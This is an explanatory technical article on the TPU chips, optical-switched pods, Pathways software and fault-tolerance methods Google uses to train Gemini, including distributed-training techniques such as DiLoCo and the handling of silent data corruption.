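# The TPU and Pathways infrastructure behind Gemini training

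## The machine: TPU chips, cubes and pods

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for machine learning and runs in its own data centers. The first one, announced in 2016, could only run finished models. A version that could also train models went into service in 2017. Google trains Gemini, the family of large AI models behind its chatbot and the AI answers in Google Search, on thousands of TPUs at a time, in machines called pods.

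Training a large model means repeating one step a very large number of times. The model is a set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, images or other data through those matrices, compare the output with the correct one, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and change it. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second (FLOP/s). No single chip has enough memory to hold a model of Gemini's size, or enough speed to train one in a useful time, so thousands of chips share every step and combine their results. Google trains Gemini synchronously, which means that no chip starts a step until all of them have finished the last one and shared what they computed.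 The machine therefore needs fast links between chips as well as fast multipliers, because slow links leave the multipliers idle at the end of every step.

### The chip

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, all at Google, 2026) covers five generations of training chips and finds that their basic plan has not changed since 2017. The plan centers on a grid of multipliers, 128 on a side in most generations. Each cell holds one number from the first of the two matrices being multiplied. Numbers from the second matrix enter at one edge and move across the grid one cell per clock tick. Every cell multiplies the number arriving by the number it holds, adds the product to a running total, and passes the total on, so that finished entries of the answer come out at the far edge. Engineers call this a systolic array. Google Cloud's product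 page, *Tensor Processing Units*, explains its advantage, which is that the chip reads each number from memory once and uses it many times.

A chip's peak speed depends on the size and number of its grids and on its clock speed. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per tick, so a grid of 128×128 cells does 32,768 operations. TPUv4, from 2021, has eight such grids and does 262,144 operations per tick. Its rated peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s therefore implies a clock of about 1.05 billion ticks per second. TPUv5p, from two years later, has the same eight grids but a peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s, so nearly all of the gain came from a faster clock.

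That peak also depends on how many bits each number uses. Google's engineers decided early on that neural networks need a wide range of magnitudes more than precision, and in 2017 they gave the TPU its own 16-bit format, BF16, with eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits. The grids multiply in BF16 and keep the running totals in 32 bits. Ironwood, the 2025 chip, also multiplies 8-bit numbers (FP8), at twice the BF16 rate. Google's announcements often quote a peak without its number format, which makes the figure nearly useless for comparing two chips.

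The grids get their numbers from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. TPUv4 can read 1.2 trillion bytes per second from this memory and perform 275 trillion FLOP/s, so it must do about 230 operations with each byte it fetches to keep the grids fully supplied. Multiplying large matrices easily exceeds this ratio because each number is used in hundreds or thousands of products. XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, schedules transfers in advance between this memory and a much smaller store on the chip, whereas many other processors rely on automatic caches.

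Each TPUv4, TPUv5p or Ironwood chip has six direct links to other TPUs, and a router on the chip forwards traffic, so chips need no separate network equipment to reach their neighbors. Google calls these links the inter-chip interconnect. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction on TPUv4 and 100 on TPUv5p and Ironwood. Small auxiliary processors called SparseCores, which take up about 5% of the chip's area, can handle much of the exchange of results while the main cores keep computing. Google originally built SparseCores for recommendation systems.

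Each chip's six links suit a layout called a 3D torus. The chips sit at the points of a three-dimensional grid, each linked to its neighbors to the left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. The last chip in every row also links back to the first, so each row forms a ring. The rings shorten the longest routes between chips. In a block of 8×8×16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around each ring, which *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) calculates as 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. Without the links that close the rings, the longest route would be 29 hops.

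### From four chips to four thousand

Four TPUs share one host, a conventional computer that supplies them with data from storage. Sixteen hosts and their 64 TPUs fill a rack, where copper cables connect the chips into a 4×4×4 block called a cube. Google builds all its larger systems from these cubes. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google chose 64 chips because a cubic block has the highest bandwidth between its two halves for a given number of chips, and copper is the cheapest way to provide that bandwidth within a rack. The next size up, 8×8×8, has 512 chips and would have needed several racks.

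A cube has six faces with 16 chips on each, and every chip on a face has an optical link pointing outward, which makes 96 links per cube. They run to optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another with tiny movable mirrors. To close the rings of a torus, the link from a chip on the left face must run to the same switch as the link from the chip opposite it on the right face. The 96 links thus form 48 pairs, and the pod needs 48 switches, one for each pair. Each switch in a TPUv4 pod has 136 ports. Eight are spares for testing and repair, and the other 128 hold one pair of links from each of the pod's 64 cubes. Each cube has 64 chips, so the pod has 4,096.

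Every cube plugs into every switch, so the mirrors determine which cubes are neighbors, wherever the racks stand. If two cubes are at opposite ends of the hall, the switches can connect the right face of the first to the left face of the second, and the right face of the second back to the left face of the first. This forms a ring eight chips long, and the software running on it cannot detect that the racks are far apart. A cube working alone has its right face connected to its own left face. The mirrors move within milliseconds. Rearranging cubes into a new torus takes around 10 seconds, according to *Gemini*, Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models.

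A set of cubes assigned to one job is a slice. On TPU v2 and v3, which had fixed wiring, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were free, and finding them became steeply harder as jobs grew. With the switches, the scheduler can assign such a job any two idle cubes. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery delayed the whole machine. From TPU v4 on, each rack could start work as soon as its own 64 chips and cables passed their tests. The switches also let Google replace a broken cube with a spare.

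Jouppi and colleagues give these figures for the three latest generations in their series:

| | TPUv4 | TPUv5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Peak per chip, BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip (GiB) | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Peak per pod, BF16 (million trillion FLOP/s) | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
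| Memory per pod (terabytes) | 131 | 851 | 1,769 |

The last row in the original is mislabeled "PetaBytes", since 9,216 chips with 192 GiB each come to about 1.77 petabytes, the figure in the paper's text. The TPUv5p total works out to 95 GiB per chip instead of 96, and Google Cloud's customer documentation, *TPU v5p*, also gives 95. Neither discrepancy matters much. Trillium, the sixth generation, is missing from the series because Google aimed it mainly at running models.

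A pod's peak performance rose about 19-fold from TPUv4 to Ironwood. Faster chips account for a factor of 8.4 and larger pods for a factor of 2.25. Nearly all of the growth in pod size came with TPUv5p, and pods have stayed at about 9,000 chips since then. A training run that needs more chips has to use several pods, connected by the slower data center network. According to Google's documentation, a customer's single slice of TPUv5p can include at most 96 of the pod's 140 cubes, or 6,144 chips.

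### The eighth generation

In April 2026 Google split its TPU line in two, with TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running models and for reinforcement learning. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) report that an 8t pod has 9,600 chips, two petabytes of memory and 121 exaflops (121 million trillion FLOP/s), nearly three times the compute of the previous generation.

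The near-threefold ratio overstates the new chip's advantage because it compares figures in different number formats. Gupta and Mugazambi list 12.6 thousand trillion FLOP/s per chip in FP4, a 4-bit format, which gives 121 exaflops for a pod of 9,600 chips. Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops is in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi also write that 4-bit numbers double the throughput of the grids. If so, an 8t pod reaches about 60 exaflops in FP8, about 1.4 times an Ironwood pod. How much of the remaining factor of two a training run gains depends on how much of its arithmetic can be done at 4-bit precision.

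Memory per chip grows only from 192 to 216 gigabytes, and memory bandwidth falls from 7,300 to 6,528 gigabytes per second. The connections between chips improve more, and Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that their bandwidth doubles. The hosts now use Axion, a processor Google designed.

Google kept the 3D torus for 8t but replaced it in 8i with a new layout called Boardfly, which has at most seven hops between any two chips. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that a torus works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, as in conventional training, but adds delay when any chip may need to reach any other. They give mixture-of-experts models as an example of the second case. These models send each piece of input to a few specialized groups of parameters, which may sit on distant chips. Gemini has been a mixture-of-experts model since at least version 2.5, so Google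 has been training it on a network that its own engineers call less than ideal for such models. Google evidently considers the added delay acceptable in training, where total throughput matters more than the delay on any one message.

In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to the TPU family. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes 8tx as a system for companies and governments that want to run models on sensitive data, with a secure hardware enclave to protect both the data and the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, it uses the same silicon as 8t, but with AMD host processors and the Boardfly network instead of the torus. Despite its name, 8tx is not a bigger training chip, and Google recommends it for training only at small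 scale. After the November announcement, Google's product page still listed both 8t and 8tx as "coming soon" for customers to rent, though Google may already be running them for itself.

### Which machine trained which Gemini

Google gave the most detail about its training hardware in its technical reports. In the 2023 report, it said it trained the Gemini 1.0 models on TPUv4 and the smaller TPUv5e, "depending on their sizes and configuration". It trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, as a single job across TPUv4 pods in several data centers, but did not say how many pods it used or for how long. For the mid-sized Gemini Pro, it said only that the main phase of training took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources.

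Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a training run on TPUv5p chips that spanned multiple 8,960-chip pods in multiple data centers. It again omits the number of pods and the length of the run. According to the paper, the Gemini 2.5 family was the first to train on TPUv5p, so Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, trained on other hardware, most likely TPUv4.

Model cards, the short summaries that Google publishes with each release, are much vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model on TPUs, using JAX, its Python library for writing models, and "ML Pathways", its system for running one program across many pods from a single controlling process. The rest of the hardware entry is general praise of TPUs for speeding up training compared with ordinary processors, often having a lot of memory, and scaling well in pods. It doesn't give the chip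 generation, the number of chips or the training time. The same sentences appear in the card for Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, although Google DeepMind introduces the Gemini 3 Pro card as having more essential information than earlier ones. These omissions hardly mattered for Gemini 2.5, because its technical report gave the chip and the pod size.

Google DeepMind (2026) was still using this wording about Tensor Processing Units in July 2026, in the hardware entry for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The flagship Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), the date also given in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of such documents. Going by that date, it could have been trained on Ironwood, the newest training chip then on general sale, or on an early batch of TPU 8t in Google's own data centers. The range of possible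 chips is at least as wide for Gemini 3 Pro. An Ironwood pod has five times the peak BF16 performance of a TPUv5p pod, so knowing only that a model was trained on "TPUs" leaves the machine's peak computing power uncertain by that factor, even if the number of pods is known.

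## Splitting one training run across pods and data centers

Engineers can divide a training run among chips in two ways. With model parallelism, many chips share one copy of the model, each storing a piece of its matrices. With data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy, process different data and average the changes they compute. Google trained Gemini Ultra with model parallelism inside each TPUv4 pod and data parallelism across pods. Training was synchronous, so every pod began each step with identical parameters. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, with data parallelism across TPUv5p pods.

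### Why the split falls at the edge of the pod

Model parallelism requires much more frequent communication than data parallelism. Each chip computes only part of a layer's output, and the next layer usually needs the rest, so the chips exchange results at almost every layer, both on the way forward through the model and on the way back. Their multipliers often sit idle until the data arrives. Under data parallelism, each pod works through its share of the batch alone, then exchanges only the gradient, once per step. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the direction and size of the change it needs.

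A pod's internal links are far faster than the network outside it. For TPUv5p, Google Cloud lists 1,200 gigabytes per second of inter-chip bandwidth per chip and 50 gigabits per second of data center network bandwidth. The first figure combines both directions, so it equals 4,800 gigabits per second each way. That is 96 times the data center network bandwidth, if the 50-gigabit figure is for one direction, as network speeds usually are. An exchange that takes 10 milliseconds inside the pod would take almost a second outside it, and model parallelism needs many such exchanges in every step.

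Google has not published the size of its larger Gemini models, so this example uses round numbers. Suppose two pods in different cities train a model with a trillion parameters, and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. Each pod then has to send the other 2 terabytes at every step. Spread evenly over a 10-second step, that comes to 0.2 terabytes, or about 1.6 terabits, per second in each direction. The chips' own network connections could easily handle this. The 8,960 chips of a TPUv5p pod have a combined bandwidth of 448 terabits per second, enough to send the whole gradient in about 0.04 seconds if each chip sends an equal share. The capacity of the fiber between the sites limits the exchange.

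The figure of 1.6 terabits per second is optimistic because the chips compute the gradient only during the backward pass, which takes roughly two-thirds of the step. Sending the gradient in that time would take 2.4 terabits per second. Shorter steps raise the requirement in proportion, to 24 terabits per second for a one-second step. Adding sites also raises it, because in the usual method, where data passes around a ring of N sites, each site sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. That is one full gradient for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

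More pods can also shorten the step. If the batch stays the same size, doubling the number of pods halves each pod's work, but the same amount of gradient data must cross between pods in half the time. Engineers can enlarge the batch instead, although very large batches can make a model learn more slowly from the same data. Distance adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers of fiber, which hardly matters in a 10-second step. The cost of long lines with enough capacity is a bigger problem. Google reported in 2023 that its network was fast enough for synchronous training between data centers, but gave no figures.

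Customers can rent a similar arrangement called Multislice. It runs one job across several slices, using up to 18,432 TPUv5p chips, three times as many as in the largest single slice.

### From a Python program to chip instructions

Researchers write the training step in JAX, Google's Python library, much as if one chip held every matrix, and add annotations that specify how to divide some of the matrices among chips. GSPMD, a part of the XLA compiler, works out a matching division for everything else, splits each operation accordingly, and inserts the communication needed between chips. "SPMD" stands for "single program, multiple data", meaning that every chip runs the same program on its own piece of the data.

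GSPMD has to work out where chips must exchange data. If two chips each hold half the columns of a matrix, each can compute half the columns of the result without the other. If each also holds half the rows of the next matrix, it can use its half of the result immediately, but it ends up with only a partial sum, so GSPMD inserts an exchange that adds the two sums. Splitting the second matrix by columns instead would require an exchange before the multiplication.

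XLA turns the result into TPU instructions with the exchanges built in, so a TPU can work for long stretches without help from its host. An additional compiler pass, called MegaScale, schedules transfers between pods in advance so that as much of the traffic as possible moves while the chips are computing. For example, the gradient for the model's last layer is ready first and can travel while the chips work on the layers before it. Google reported that step times varied very little under this schedule, which is important in a synchronous run because the slowest pod sets the pace for all the others.

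### One controller for every pod

The compiled program still has to start on thousands of chips at the right moment. Ordinary JAX uses a multi-controller design, in which every host runs its own copy of the program and gives instructions to the chips attached to it. The instructions arrive quickly because they stay inside the machine. But if different chips need to do different things, programmers must write much of the coordination themselves. In 2022, multi-controller JAX was also limited to one pod, because it could exchange data between chips only over the inter-chip interconnect.

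Google built Pathways, a single-controller system in which one Python process sends instructions to all the hosts. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explains why earlier systems of this kind were slow. Instructions have to cross the data center network, which typically takes about ten times as long as reaching a chip from its own host. TensorFlow, Google's older machine learning framework, also kept a separate record of each connection between pieces of a computation, which could mean millions of records for thousands of chips. Pathways records an operation as a single item, however many chips share it.

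A controller must also start TPU programs as a group and in the same order on every chip, because a TPU runs one program at a time and cannot pause it to run another. Suppose programs A and B both need chips 1 and 2. If chip 1 starts A while chip 2 starts B, each chip will wait forever for the other to join its program's data exchange. Pathways prevents this with a central scheduler for each island, its name for a set of chips joined by their own fast links. The scheduler puts all the island's programs into one order.

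Pathways hides the delay of the longer route by preparing later work before earlier work has finished. Before a host can start a computation, it must reserve memory for the inputs and tell the previous host where to send them. If each host waits for the previous host to queue its work, short computations finish faster than the hosts can prepare new ones, and the chips run out of work. Because the sizes of an XLA program's inputs and outputs are known before any data exists, Pathways can let all the hosts prepare at once, and it sends the scheduler a single message describing a series of computations. When the size of a later computation depends on an earlier result, Pathways has to prepare the computations one at a time.

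In 2022 experiments, Barham and colleagues ran a trivial computation and gradually lengthened it until Pathways kept up with ordinary JAX. The computation had to last at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs with 16 hosts, and 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs with 512 hosts. A full TPUv5p pod has 2,240 hosts, so if this minimum grew in proportion to the number of hosts, it would be about 150 milliseconds, still short compared with a training step of several seconds.

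Barham and colleagues also trained real models, using four sizes of T5, an earlier Google language model, with 270 million to 11 billion parameters. Throughput was again identical on the two systems at every size. In another test, they split the successive layers of a 3-billion-parameter model across four islands of 32 TPU cores each. It processed 131,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, the same as on a single island of 128 cores. Model parallelism can therefore work across the slower network if each island sends only its last layer's output to the next. Google nevertheless chose data parallelism between pods for Gemini.

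The test closest to Gemini's arrangement trained models of 64 and 136 billion parameters using data parallelism between two islands. Training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single island with the same total number of chips. Combining the gradients moved 457 gigabytes between the islands for the smaller model and 1,030 for the larger. That is a little over seven bytes per parameter, roughly what sending 4-byte gradients in both directions would require. The islands had at most 1,024 cores each and communicated over a data center network, so the test measured the slowdown from splitting training between islands but not the effect of long distances.

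### Training with less communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also been working on a method that avoids the exchange at every step. It is called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Several groups of chips start with the same parameters, and each trains alone on its own data for a number of steps, for example 100. Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For M groups, the average difference is

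Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start stands for the shared parameters and θ_m for those of group m. A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_start, carrying over some momentum from previous updates. All the groups then continue from the new shared parameters.

Exchanging once in 100 steps reduces total traffic 100-fold, but the traffic arrives in one burst while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the groups exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, keep training during the exchange, and compress each number they sent to 4 bits. In the trillion-parameter example, an exchange every 100 steps would cut the average traffic from 1.6 terabits per second to 16 gigabits per second, and 4-bit numbers would cut it further to 4 gigabits per second.

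Each group needs extra memory to store the shared parameters and the second optimizer's momentum. These add two-thirds to the memory that the parameters and the usual optimizer take up. Most of the extra data can stay in the hosts' memory, and Douillard and colleagues calculate that a 100-billion-parameter model would need only about 2% more memory on the chips.

The larger risk is to the quality of the model, since the groups' copies diverge between exchanges and merge updates that are already a few steps old. With two groups and models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found about the same quality as with ordinary data parallelism. For 10 and 100 billion parameters, they only simulated how busy the chips would be. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by other researchers, tested training during the exchange without the staggered schedule, on a model of 1.5 billion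 parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps in one configuration and about 500 in another. The paper concludes that exchanging the model in parts is crucial to stability, so an engineer can't safely adopt one piece of the method alone.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all groups to stay in step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) removed that requirement. Each group trains at its own pace, while a central program on ordinary processors collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends back the result. The program can proceed with only one group but waits briefly for others when there is time. In a test mixing two TPU generations, a small model's average vision score was 25.7 without this short wait, 37.0 with it, and 37.6 when the program waited for every group. The short wait left no chips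 idle.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated how much bandwidth each site would need, in gigabits per second, to keep chips computing 95% of the time on a 5-billion-parameter model:

| Sites | Step length | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
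| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, uses the most favorable comparison in the table, 198 against 0.84. About a quarter of that advantage would remain without the 4-bit compression. The announcement also compares goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, in a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. Decoupled DiLoCo reaches 88%, and data parallelism that stops completely at every failure reaches 27%. But data parallelism that continues on the remaining chips, as the Gemini 2.5 run could, reaches 58% in the same simulation.

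The team actually trained only models much smaller than a flagship Gemini is likely to be. They compared quality on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and on mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion at a time. At 9 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on vision tests. It was slightly behind on vision at all three sizes in that series. Quality also fell slightly with 16 groups. More training data helped. A 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. That is encouraging for large runs, which use a lot of data, but the method still needs to be tested on a large model.

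The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the connections carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The technical paper gives a speedup of more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve extra bandwidth, and nobody had done so for the conventional run. The result therefore supports the claim that DiLoCo can use scattered spare chips more strongly than the claim that it would beat synchronous training on a well-prepared network.

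No Gemini model is known to have used DiLoCo. Google describes the training of Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 as synchronous, and the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used versions of Gemma 4, from Google's family of smaller open models. Douillard calls tight synchronization "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" and presents the new method as preparation for larger ones. There is less evidence about later Gemini models. The Gemini 3 Pro model card mentions Pathways, but Decoupled DiLoCo also runs on Pathways, so this doesn't show which method Google used. A switch to DiLoCo would matter for oversight, because many monitoring proposals assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

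### Plans for a million chips

Google announced a new data center network, Virgo, in April 2026. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that it has four times the bandwidth of previous generations and can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, in one data center. They write that it can also join more than a million chips across several sites into one training cluster under Pathways and JAX. That would take over 100 pods and at least eight data centers of that size. In September, Lin (2026) reported in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* that Google had described its multi-site plans at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show, and that electric power becomes the bottleneck as the system grows.

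These statements concern what the network can connect, and Google has not named a model trained at that scale. It has documented that Gemini 2.5 was trained on "multiple" TPUv5p pods, which means at least 17,920 chips. The true number may be several times higher, but a million is 56 times that minimum. Vahdat and Lohmeyer promise that speed will increase nearly in proportion to the number of chips, but they give no measurements from a training run and do not specify whether a million chips would train synchronously.

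Traffic between sites doesn't necessarily rule that out. Pods at the same site can add up their gradients first, so each site sends only one combined gradient. With eight sites, each site in the trillion-parameter example would need to send about 2.8 terabits per second, whether it had one pod or 14. Hardware failures are harder to contain. If each chip failed once a year on average, the deliberately severe rate used in the Decoupled DiLoCo simulations, a million chips would have a failure about every 32 seconds. In a strictly synchronous run, each failure would hold up all the other chips.

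## Keeping the run going when hardware fails

When thousands of chips train in step, one failed process interrupts the whole job, because every TPU process has to be running at the same moment for the chips to update the parameters (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024, *Resiliency at Scale*).

A slice of 2,048 TPUs has 512 hosts. Suppose each host is up 99.9% of the time and hosts fail independently. The chance that all 512 are up at a given moment is 0.999^512, or about 60%. If each host were up 99% of the time, the chance would be 0.6%. Chips, cables and power supplies fail as well, so a large slice needs a way to replace broken parts quickly.

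### Spare cubes

Google keeps more cubes in a pod than its largest jobs need, and the optical switches let a spare replace a failed cube anywhere in the pod. If each host is up 99.9% of the time, all 16 hosts of a cube are up 98.4% of the time, so on average only two or three of an Ironwood pod's 144 cubes would be down at once. Jouppi and colleagues point out that four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares, so the jobs would almost never run short. This is why Google gave the pod about 9,000 chips instead of a power of two. For Gemini Ultra, Google also reserved a few cubes in each TPUv4 pod as standbys and to allow rolling maintenance.

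Actual cubes seem to be less reliable than this example assumes. In *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, Vasudev and Pichika (2026) report that 130 of an Ironwood pod's 144 cubes, or 8,320 chips, are available for 95% of the month. They count a cube as unhealthy if a single chip or link in it has failed, although customers can still use the rest of that cube for smaller jobs. The figure comes from a binomial model, which assumes that every cube has the same, independent chance of being healthy. Working backwards from 130 cubes puts that chance at about 93.5%. Without spares, a 2,048-chip slice would then have all 32 of its cubes healthy only about 12% of the time.

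Vasudev and Pichika recommend planning for 125 cubes for jobs that need 99% availability. The model would allow 127 at the same 93.5%, so Google may have left a margin, perhaps because some faults disable several cubes at once.

Zu and colleagues describe how a TPUv4 pod replaces a faulty cube. A program on each host monitors the host's four TPUs and their links. When it finds a serious fault, it alerts Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, which warns the affected job so that the job can save its state if there is time. Borg then picks healthy cubes, the optical switches connect them, and each host runs a small test workload before training resumes. Replacing a cube doesn't fix a broken optical switch, because every cube in the pod has links to it. In that case, the chips send their traffic around the missing links. In a test on a single cube, this reduced throughput by about 8% when every chip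 was sending data to every other chip.

With these methods, TPUv4 pods reached 99.98% availability, and hardware outages affected about 1% of training jobs. Most of those jobs are far smaller than a Gemini run, which uses so many chips for so long that some are certain to fail. Availability also measures only whether the hardware is usable, and a job still has to recover its progress after it receives a replacement cube.

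### Recovering without starting over

The usual safeguard is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and optimizer state that the job writes to storage at intervals. After a failure, every chip loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but put more load on storage. Larger runs fail more often, and each failure idles more chips.

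For Gemini 1.0, Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory, including the one that data parallelism already supplies in each pod. When hardware failed, the job recovered directly from an intact copy instead of reading an old one from storage. Google reports that recovery was faster than with PaLM and PaLM 2, its previous large language models, even though the Gemini job was much bigger. It credits this faster recovery with raising goodput, the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, from 85% to 97% on its largest training job. With that increase, the same machine could finish about 14% more training in a given period.

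After a hardware failure, a job could wait 10 minutes or more for healthy machines, however quickly the model could be restored. For Gemini 2.5, Google removed most of that wait. When part of the hardware failed, the system dropped the affected slice, rearranged the work and continued on the others. Training lost tens of seconds per interruption, then ran at around 97% of full speed until the slice recovered. Google calls this slice-granularity elasticity and says it was relatively simple to build because Pathways controls all the chips from one program.

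Google reports hardware interruptions "multiple times per hour" during the Gemini 2.5 run. With three interruptions an hour, the run would lose 30 minutes of every hour if each pause lasted 10 minutes, but only 2 minutes if each lasted 40 seconds. If each slice then took 10 minutes to recover, the run would also spend half of every hour at 97% speed, losing the equivalent of another 0.9 minutes.

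The assumed 2 minutes agrees well with Google's accounts. The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining 6.6% went to these reconfigurations, or about 2 minutes per hour, and the other half went to rare cases in which elasticity failed.

Meta found similar numbers on GPUs, the chips most other AI developers use. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Recovery slows down as the job grows. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. When Meta's engineers took only the affected group of GPUs offline and let the others continue, the stall fell to 3 minutes and the share of time spent training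 rose to 80%.

If training continues without one group, some steps use less data than others, which might harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on final quality, but they had to extrapolate from experiments on 256 GPUs.

Stopping less often also keeps power draw steadier. When a large training job halts or restarts, it can change a site's power draw by megawatts within seconds (*Ironwood* slides, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025). Ironwood has hardware and software features to smooth out these swings.

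### Wrong results without an error

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error, so unlike a crash, it can go unnoticed. In synchronous training, the wrong number enters the gradient, the exchange between pods spreads it to every copy of the model, and later steps build on it. Spare copies in memory don't help once they contain the same error. Engineers have to find the faulty chip among thousands, work out when it began to fail, and restore a state from before then.

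In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that silent data corruption can look like harmless numerical noise, but can also cause sudden jumps in the model's error, stalled progress or lasting damage to the parameters. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, abruptly jumped above 10 million. Numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions to Meta's job, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all of them to seven hosts, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

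When Google trained Gemini 1.0, it expected silent data corruption to affect the run every week or two. Its main tool for finding the cause was deterministic replay. Google made its training system fully deterministic, so healthy chips that repeat a step with the same data and parameters get bit-for-bit identical results. If the results differ, some hardware has computed incorrectly. Google also tested idle machines to catch faulty chips before they joined a job. The same determinism could help outsiders check a developer's claims about a training run.

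On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, and Google then had to repeat a large number of steps that might be corrupt. For Gemini 2.5 it automated the search:

1. The system watches the training metrics and immediately repeats any step that looks suspicious.
2. Each chip produces checksums, short numbers computed from its intermediate results.
3. The system compares the checksums to find the chip where the results went wrong.
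4. It removes that chip from the job.

Google says its method identifies chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes. Altenbernd and colleagues tested a similar remedy, recomputing the latest step after detecting a problem, on models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that it effectively limited the damage.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. That is about 1 corrupted step in 6,700, or one every 18 or 19 hours if each step took 10 seconds. The other 94% of replays were false alarms, but all the replays together added only about 0.25% to the computing. Missing a real fault could waste hours, so it makes sense to replay a step even on weak evidence of corruption.

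The true rate of corruption could be higher than 1 in 6,700, because the system repeats only steps with suspicious metrics. An error small enough to look like ordinary noise would not trigger a replay. A chip that makes the same mistake every time could also go undetected if it repeats its own work, since the two results would match.

Jouppi and colleagues describe two features of the Ironwood chip that cover some of these gaps. One is a self-test engine in the chip's grids of multipliers, which runs test calculations during manufacturing, when the chip first arrives in the data center, and later during its working life. The engine can find permanent defects that training metrics miss.

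Ironwood's other safeguard checks the vector unit, the part of the chip that handles arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. The unit has many parallel lanes, and its instructions often leave some slots idle. The chip picks instructions at random and uses the idle slots to repeat work from the odd-numbered lanes on the even-numbered ones. Because a different circuit repeats the work, the check can expose a lane that makes the same mistake every time. Jouppi and colleagues report that the check doesn't reduce performance and has consistently found defective chips that passed every other test, though they don't say how many. The check doesn't cover the matrix grids, which still depend on the self-test and on replaying whole steps.

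### What the goodput figures measure

The goodput figures of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5 are less similar than Jouppi and colleagues suggest when they call the first "a similar measure at a smaller scale". The 97% counts only useful new steps, while the 93% (93.4% before rounding) counts all the time the TPUs spent computing, whether or not the work was new. Google reports that around 4.5% of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks made while engineers debugged the model. If those steps took as long as any others, new steps took up about 89% of the time (0.934 × 0.955).

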